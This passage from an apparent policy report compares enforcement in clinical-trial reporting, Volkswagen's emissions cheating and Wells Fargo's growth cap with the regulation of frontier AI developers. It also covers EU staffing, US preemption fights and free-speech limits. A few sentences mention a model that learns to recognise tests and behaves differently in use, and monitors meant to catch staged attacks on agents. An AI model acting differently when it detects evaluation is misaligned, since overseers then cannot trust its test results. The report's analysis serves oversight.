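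But the daily fine can't start until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, sends the notice. A sponsor can miss the deadline, wait to see whether a notice arrives, and then post the results within 30 days. It risks only the first $10,000, so the expected penalty is tiny unless the FDA sends notices routinely.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020), was the first full check of the new rule. The researchers downloaded the whole register, which held 316,342 trials in September 2019, and wrote software to identify those that the rule covered and whose reporting deadline had passed. After they excluded trials that had permission to report late or whose status was unclear from the public data, 4,209 remained.

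Sponsors had reported 1,722 of the 4,209 trials on time (40.9%), another 964 late and 1,523 not at all. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that many of the failures came from poor organisation. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Some companies may have had results they didn't want known, although the study didn't test this.

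DeVito and colleagues found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the rule. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines. Their method, described in the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, assumes that each sponsor gets a notice the day after it misses its deadline, so the estimate is an upper limit.

Three academics at Oxford could audit compliance with a national law because the register is public and the law holds sponsors to their own entries. A sponsor that appears late only because it entered the wrong completion date is still in breach.

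### Letters that worked and fines that never came

The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. A summer 2026 copy of the table in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists eight notices and no penalties. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October. A campaign group had petitioned the FDA to impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

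The FDA's warnings about missing trial results appear to work. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained all 58 warnings that the FDA had sent since 2013, of which 57 concerned missing results. More than 90% of those 57 recipients had since reported their results, typically within about three weeks. The FDA hardly used this inexpensive and apparently effective tool, even though nearly 3,000 other trials had no results at the time.

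Some of the recipients might have reported anyway. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* gives a more cautious estimate of a reminder's effect, based on a randomised trial. Six months after researchers emailed the investigators of completed trials, results were available for 24% of the trials in the reminder group and 14% in the control group. A letter from a regulator that can impose fines probably has more effect than an email from researchers, but nobody has tested that.

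On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results from more than 3,000 trials. Its analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered. An independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. The figures differ partly because officials have to search each trial's files to establish whether the law applies. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, calls the law badly written for this reason and says that the FDA has never imposed a fine.

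Both figures are lower than the 36% that were missing in 2019. The drop is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because older trials have had longer to report. The share reported on time is a better measure. Ramachandran and colleagues found that it was about 40% in 2021, the same as before.

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable results. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two lawyers who advise sponsors said that many don't know about the duty or forget the deadline. Reminders would be enough for sponsors who forget, but those hiding bad results need a fine. If the FDA automatically sent a notice after every missed deadline and started the daily fine 30 days later, it wouldn't have to work out why each sponsor was late, but it would need a rule clear enough for software to apply.

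### Volkswagen: clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

American carmakers test their own models for pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies largely on those results when it approves a model for sale. For decades the test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published sequence of speeds, so a car that could recognise the sequence could behave differently during the test.

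From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected emissions tests. It used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

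Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show Europeans that diesel cars could meet stricter US emissions limits, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to test some. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. But both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

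The engineers had found a gap but did not know its cause. Volkswagen told officials that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference. In September 2015, after selling the cars for about seven years, Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

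Officials could have checked cars' emissions on the road much sooner. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled US government claims that their engines ran cleaner in the test than on the highway. On-road testing of trucks followed, but regulators didn't make it routine for cars. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre measured diesel cars on the road in Europe and found them emitting several times the limit. Europe's official test was still done only in the laboratory until 2017.

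Volkswagen had put software that cheated emissions tests in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the US, mostly on buying back or repairing cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid another $4.3 billion, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. In total, the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. Volkswagen would not have taken the risk if it had expected penalties this large, so its managers must have thought detection very unlikely, and the cheating did go undetected for most of a decade.

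Regulators also changed the tests. Within days of the scandal, the EPA told carmakers it would add tests under driving conditions it wouldn't disclose in advance. Since September 2017 the EU has required road tests for new models, although it first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to check cars already on sale and fine the maker up to €30,000 for each faulty one. Later road measurements found much lower emissions from new diesel cars, which is better evidence of compliance than more laboratory passes would be.

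### Examiners who work inside the bank

The largest American banks have resident examiners, government officials who work at the bank full time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Examiners read internal risk reports and question staff, and the bank has to give them the records they ask for. When examiners find a fault, they usually write to the bank in confidence and ask it to fix the problem.

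Some evidence suggests that closer supervision helps. The biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district get the most attention from supervisors, so a bank of a given size may be supervised closely in one district and much less in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used this difference in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) and found that the closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly. The study measures how much attention a bank received, so it can't isolate the effect of stationing supervisors inside the bank.

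Examiners have also missed or tolerated serious problems. JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from the OCC, but also that examiners hadn't followed up when the bank's routine reports showed traders breaking risk limits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review (Barr, 2023). Its supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but were too slow to make the bank fix them.

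Wells Fargo gave branch staff sales targets so high that many opened accounts without the customer's consent. The OCC's review of its own work, published in 2017, found that examiners had learned in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. The examiners raised these with a senior executive, but the review found no record that they investigated further. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales culture in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015.

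### The cap on Wells Fargo

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. It had earned nearly $23 billion the year before, so the penalties were about three days' profit. It also dismissed about 5,300 employees, and later estimated that staff might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts.

On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its governance and controls. The bank could go on lending and taking deposits, but it could expand one business only by shrinking another. The order also required an outside review of the repairs, with a first deadline of 30 September 2018. The Fed didn't lift the cap until 3 June 2025.

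Estimates of the cost vary widely. The bank first predicted that the order would reduce its 2018 profit by up to $400 million. Bloomberg estimated in August 2020 that it had lost about $4 billion in profit so far. By the end of 2024, JPMorgan's assets had grown by nearly 60% since 2017 and Bank of America's by more than 40%, while Wells Fargo's had hardly changed. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 40% and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, the cap was costing it about $7.8 billion a year by then:

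$1.95 trillion × 0.4 × 0.01 = $7.8 billion

With growth of 20% and a return of 0.5%, the cost would be about $2 billion a year. This lower figure is plausible, because a bank with a damaged reputation might well have grown more slowly than its rivals anyway. On either estimate, the annual cost was far larger than the 2016 fine, and it rose as competitors grew.

The bank changed its chief executive twice after the scandal broke, replaced several directors and hired thousands of people to manage risk. The cap was not the only pressure on the bank, because other regulators imposed large penalties in the same years. It also didn't protect customers quickly. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over failures that included wrongly repossessing cars, and some of those failures had continued while the cap was in force. The cap gave managers a lasting reason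 to finish the reforms, but it did not itself stop any particular abuse.

### How AI developers compare

| | Clinical trials | Volkswagen | Wells Fargo | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Anyone can check the register for results | Yes, with a car and portable instruments | No | Only on released models |
| Is there an agreed measure? | Results posted by a set date | Nitrogen oxides per mile | No single measure | For paperwork and deadlines, but rarely for danger |
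| Does the regulator have staff inside? | No | No | Yes | No; a few outside evaluators work there by invitation |
| Does the sanction grow until the fault is repaired? | In law, but the FDA hasn't used it | Approval withheld until the company explained | Yes | Daily fines appear in proposals |

The West Virginia engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars on the road. But someone who tests a hosted AI model sends every question to the developer's computers, where the company can see the account and may recognise the tester. An authority could reduce this problem by buying ordinary accounts under names the developer doesn't know, if the law protected it from terms of use that forbid such testing. It couldn't buy access to a model that the developer uses only internally. For those models, the closest equivalent to a road test is to examine the log of the model's everyday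 work, which the developer holds.

A gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is also weaker evidence of an AI developer's intentions, since the model may have learned to recognise tests by itself. An authority can avoid arguing about motives by withholding approval until the developer explains the gap. Car regulators did this in 2015, when they held back approval of a carmaker's next model until the company had explained the gap in the last one. Most governments have no such approval to withhold from an AI developer, so a legislature would have to create an approval requirement.

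The road tests were persuasive because "15 times the limit" meant the same thing to Volkswagen, California and a court. There is no comparable unit for a model's tendency to attack computer systems. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute got different impressions of the same model from different simulations, and both could defend their method. But an authority could track some useful figures as easily as overdue trial results, such as the hours between an incident and the developer's discovery of it, or the percentage of agent runs that the company's monitors covered. If developers had to enter these figures in a public register and were accountable for their accuracy, researchers could do much of the checking, as the Oxford team did.

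To check things that are harder to count, officials need people who can look around inside a company. Bank examiners can demand records, and the bank doesn't choose its examiners. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there only because the companies invited them. Governments would also need many more specialists. The EU's AI Office had roughly 40 people working on AI safety for the whole industry, fewer than the number of examiners the OCC had at one bank in 2012.

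The banking failures suggest that regulators with access to a company should have a duty to act on what they find. For example, if an examiner found that an AI developer's test machines could reach the internet, the law could give the company 14 days to fix the fault. If the company missed that deadline, a named senior official would have to restrict its testing or publish a reason for not doing so. This would make it harder for regulators to leave an examiner's warning unaddressed for years, as they did with the one about Wells Fargo.

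A growth cap would hurt an AI developer much sooner than it hurt Wells Fargo, because AI companies grow so quickly. JPMorgan's assets grew by about 7% a year during the cap. Suppose a developer earns R a month, would have grown by a fraction g each month, and instead stays level because of a cap. After T months it has lost:

lost revenue = R × Σ [(1 + g)^t − 1], for t from 1 to T

If R is $3.9 billion, the monthly equivalent of Anthropic's run rate in May 2026, and the growth rate is an invented 5% a month, the loss is about $1.2 billion after three months, $4.5 billion after six and $18 billion after a year. It passes $1.4 billion, the EU AI Act's 3% maximum fine for a model developer of that size, during the fourth month. A developer that repaired the fault within a few weeks would lose comparatively little. Officials could therefore impose a cap for a moderate fault without first choosing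 the right size of fine.

Regulators would still have to choose what to cap. A limit on new customers would cost the company money but leave a dangerous internal model running. If the fault lies in how the company supervises its own agents, a limit on those agents' computing power would both reduce the risk and put pressure on the company. Existing customers of its released models, such as hospitals, would keep their service.

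The authority should also write down at the start what counts as a repair. The Fed asked for better governance and controls, which no single test can confirm, and the bank spent years trying to satisfy the Fed. For an AI developer, the order could require, for example, that outside testers fail for 30 days to reach the internet from any test machine, and that the company's monitors catch 95% of the testers' staged attacks. Once the developer had passed both tests, an official would have to find a new fault to keep the cap.

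## When the authority is divided, dependent or unfair

The FDA had the power to fine sponsors for failing to report trial results but never used it. An authority over AI developers may also leave its powers unused because it has too few staff, another government is blocking it, or it depends on the company it should punish. It may also use its powers for political reasons.

### Who can test and who can act

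Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

Many of these governments have given enforcement powers to other bodies. The survey counted 144 organisations with some role in governing AI, and 48% of them can enforce rules. Most are older bodies, such as financial supervisors and data protection authorities. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office proposed in a bill but not yet created. A financial supervisor can therefore punish a bank for using a model carelessly but can't test the model itself, and the institute that can test it has no enforcement powers.

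A government could require a regulator to respond in writing whenever the institute reports a dangerous result. Developers would still need to be under a legal duty that the regulator could enforce. According to the survey's abstract, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the survey's detailed findings also list one in South Korea.

Written laws don't always show how much power officials have. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but its government can probably get a good deal of compliance from companies that want to sell to it.

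### Staff and pay

The AI Office's unit for the most capable models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other reports from those weeks give 35 and 37. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, 2026) described 38 people as an addition to the Office, but these may be the same staff, because the number is so close to the unit's size. About ten companies received the Office's safety questions in August, so the unit had fewer than four people for each company.

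Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. Even if all 40 went to the safety unit, it would have fewer than half of the 160 people Pour Demain recommended.

The EU AI Office has hired slowly, partly because EU pay scales are rigid, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The official who took over in January 2026 had worked on telecoms policy and had no direct experience in AI safety. The Office has since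 appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser, but it needs many more experts.

Paying 160 people $120,000 each would cost $19 million a year, which a developer with annualized revenue of $47 billion takes in within four hours. A levy on developers could easily cover even triple those salaries. The EU would first have to exempt these jobs from its normal pay scales, which other departments might resent.

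The US government has renamed its testing centre twice, from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how recent leadership and staffing changes have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

### Washington against the states

American states have written the country's binding rules on frontier models, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws without a new statute. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but an executive order only instructs federal officials, so it can't repeal a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the administration's approach with airline regulation, where Congress barred states from setting prices and routes.

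Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore relied on lawsuits and money. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department memo that created the task force gives as one ground for these challenges that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

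Colorado was an early target. Its 2024 law required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, before any ruling, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, but the administration got much of what it wanted without proving its case.

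In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

### What the November elections changed

The leading attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was the FRONTIER Act. Its June draft would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The introduced bill would bar new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't take effect until 2028, so lawyers could argue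 over whether it counts as new. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The elections made a broad override of state laws much less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill would make it a "floor" that leaves stronger state laws in place. A coalition had asked the Senate for the same thing in September, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

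Even if federal law sets only a floor, someone must decide which law is stronger. Suppose a federal law required companies to report serious incidents within seven days, while a state allowed 15 days but also covered near misses. Neither law would be clearly stronger overall. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by requiring that laws be compared one duty at a time. The seven-day deadline would then apply to serious incidents, and the state's rule on near misses would remain in force.

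Democrats can't pass such a law alone because they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, and a presidential veto would stop a bill that overcame one. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the executive order, the task force and the Federal Trade Commission's policy also remain in place after the election. State laws may well stay in force while federal lawyers keep challenging them.

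Democrats also gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and will hold 30 governorships. Developers may therefore face more state investigations even if Congress does nothing. State officials can share evidence and staff, but they can't easily match the technical knowledge of a national testing centre.

### American pressure on Brussels

In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for large digital platforms. Soares reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission's power to fine AI developers under the AI Act, a separate law, began days later. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

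The EU is exposed to such pressure because its governments and companies rely heavily on American software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that the Commission had yet to decide whether to tighten its rules, given the economic and geopolitical risks. European politicians and companies have their own worries about competitiveness, so American pressure can't explain all of the delay.

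The pressure hasn't stopped enforcement. The Commission announced Google's fine despite earlier American complaints, and it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Its caution about opening formal proceedings against them could come from fear of retaliation, a lack of staff, or doubt about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered most. The Commission could make its motives easier to judge by setting dates for its decisions and publicly explaining any delays.

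### Would developers leave?

Developers sometimes warn that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the EU's code of practice. In December 2026 Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, told a panel that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

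Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, but mostly because of other laws:

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | Delayed in June 2024, then launched in March 2025 with fewer features | Privacy |
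| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Competition |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Licences from 2024 excluded companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; the main dispute concerned privacy |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all of these decisions. Apple said it delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms that covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. European Mac owners could use the features in English months before iPhone owners could. If the AI Act had been the obstacle, Apple would have had the same reason to withhold them from both.

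The coming Act may still have contributed to Meta's complaint about unpredictability. These cases also can't show what developers will do now that the Commission can fine them under the Act.

Developers probably won't leave the EU to avoid paperwork, but they might leave a small country. Suppose a company with $47 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps 20% as profit. Leaving would cost it about $1.9 billion a year, while 100 compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $40 million. In a country that provided 0.1% of its revenue, the company would make about $9 million in profit, so it might well leave rather than hire those 100 people. (This is a rough comparison, and the shares, profit margin and staff costs are invented.) Small countries could reduce this risk by accepting documents the company has already prepared for the EU.

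Delaying a launch in the EU costs a developer much less than leaving the market, so a developer could release each model there three months late and use the wait as an argument against the rules. An authority can weaken that argument by publishing how long each review took, since the developer may also have been waiting for translations or spare computing power.

Moving a head office wouldn't free a company from the EU Act, which applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU. Rules on internal use are easier to escape. A developer could train a model in a country without such rules, use it there for research and never sell it. The developer would have to move or rent enormous numbers of chips, but a company that is building new data centres anyway can choose where to put them.

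### Punishing a company the state needs

A government may need a developer to defend its networks, support economic growth or stay ahead of a rival country. Shutting the developer down would then harm the government's own interests. The developer knows this, so it takes the threat of a shutdown less seriously and has less reason to obey. The problem gets worse as the government uses the developer's models in more of its work.

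In a Mississippi pollution case, the American government tried to protect an AI company for this kind of reason. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups sued xAI for running dozens of gas turbines without a permit to power a $20 billion data centre. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data centre "critical to the economy" and saying that the military needed it. Mississippi had decided that no permit was required, so the company may not have broken the law, but the department didn't rely on that point alone.

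In an older example from banking, the British bank HSBC admitted in 2012 to failures that had let drug cartels launder money through its American branch. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided a criminal conviction. A congressional report later found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because the officials feared that charges would harm the financial system.

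The best reply is that a government can usually punish a company without interrupting the service it needs from that company. The Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing for seven years while customers kept their accounts. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the US aviation regulator limited Boeing, one of the country's largest exporters and arms suppliers, to building 38 of the planes a month. It didn't raise the limit until October 2025, and airlines kept flying the planes they had.

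The same approach would work for a developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down its model would cost the country $5 billion, stopping it from taking new customers would cost $200 million, and the government values future compliance at $1 billion. The government wouldn't carry out a threat to shut down the model, but it would have good reason to carry out a threat to block new customers.

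Competition between developers also reduces dependence. If the military can move its work to another model within a month, it can restrict one supplier without serious disruption. Agencies could require this in their contracts and practise switching before they have to. Europe is in a harder position, because the strongest alternatives to one American model are usually other American models.

The argument about a rival country is stronger when a rule slows every developer at once. Restricting one company for a month would shrink a country's lead only slightly if others kept working. Halting all of them for a year could shrink it much more, and officials would probably hesitate to order that. But a country can also lose its lead through lax enforcement, for instance if a rival steals the weights of a badly protected model.

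Governments sometimes punish companies they depend on. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic while it was still using Claude, but it was punishing the company for keeping use limits. A government may accept the disruption of such a fight to defend its own authority but not to protect safety.

### Enforcing the law against opponents

An authority can enforce selectively by punishing critics or sparing friends. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law in August 2026, as well as supporting the company in Mississippi and Colorado. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had given more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor. In the same year, the administration blacklisted Anthropic, and a federal judge found that this was retaliation for the company's public criticism.

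This pattern doesn't prove favouritism in each case. The department had a general policy of opposing state AI laws and might have joined the Colorado and Minnesota cases whoever had brought them. The administration also accuses the states of political coercion. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quotes a senior official as saying that Colorado's law would make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (a reference to diversity policies).

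A company that officials punish unfairly can go to court. A decision not to act against a company is harder to challenge, because the people who might be harmed often don't know about the decision. Private lawsuits can help, but in the Mississippi case the Justice Department argued that enforcing federal law is ultimately the executive's responsibility and not that of "private interest groups". If courts agreed, a president could protect a company by not enforcing the law against it. State attorneys general are a useful safeguard against this, which is a reason to keep some of their powers even under a strong federal law.

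An office with 36 people can't investigate every company, so its choices can look biased, and the companies it picks will ask why. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned the Commission not to set its priorities by headlines about hacking and loss of control. The Office could publish its criteria for choosing cases and pick some companies at random for routine inspections.

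### What fair procedure costs in time

| Check | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Officials inventing a test for one company | Months of drafting, but little delay once a case begins |
| Written evidence | Orders based on rumour or a private conversation | Hours or days if officials already have the test results |
| Appeal after an order | A mistaken order becoming permanent | None at first, but possibly years of uncertainty |
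| A judge's approval before an order | An unjustified order taking effect | Days for an urgent decision, often months for a full one |

Published standards and written evidence are easy enough to provide that they can be required in almost every case. Because no finding was published to support the Fable 5 order, outsiders couldn't tell whether a rival with the same fault would have been treated the same way. Officials can keep the details of an attack secret and still publish the test they used, the score and the threshold.

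Courts can rule quickly when they have to. Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order on 29 July. The judge denied that request two days later and a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm.

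Full decisions take longer. Anthropic waited 171 days for a judgment in California on its blacklisting and 200 days for the one in Washington. European appeals can be much slower. Google contested a 2017 competition fine until September 2024, when the EU's highest court upheld it. An authority can allow for these delays by keeping urgent orders narrow and short-lived and delaying heavy fines until a court has had time to examine the evidence.

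### Compelled disclosure and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. xAI argued that the disclosure duties in Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law forced it to speak, and that the law's rules on discrimination would force it to change the output of its model Grok, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on either argument.

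Older cases suggest how far a state can go in requiring disclosure. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced the companies to take positions on disputed political questions.

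A requirement to report the date of an incident, the amount of training computation or a test score looks more like the first case. Requiring companies to publish an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe is easier to challenge, because experts disagree about that question. A state can reduce the risk by asking for facts and methods, and by collecting sensitive assessments privately instead of making companies publish them. But outsiders would find private reports harder to check, so the public would depend more on the authority's competence.

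### Limits on publishing a model

A ban on publishing open weights raises a harder free-speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, so the government had to meet a less demanding test.

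Model weights don't fit these cases neatly. They look more like a machine than an essay, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn an argument. But researchers publish and study weights to learn how models work, and a ban would stop some of that research. A government would have a stronger case for restricting a model because it had carried out serious cyberattacks in tests than because of its political answers. It would also have to show that a narrower measure, such as a delay while defenders fixed the flaws, wouldn't be enough.

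Requiring permission before publication is especially risky for the government, because courts distrust any system that lets officials block speech before justifying it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that the ban is justified. A licensing law for open weights could follow the same rule. The authority might have 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish it unless officials had asked a judge to block publication. Thirty days is short for a thorough test, so the authority would need evaluators ready to start on the first day.
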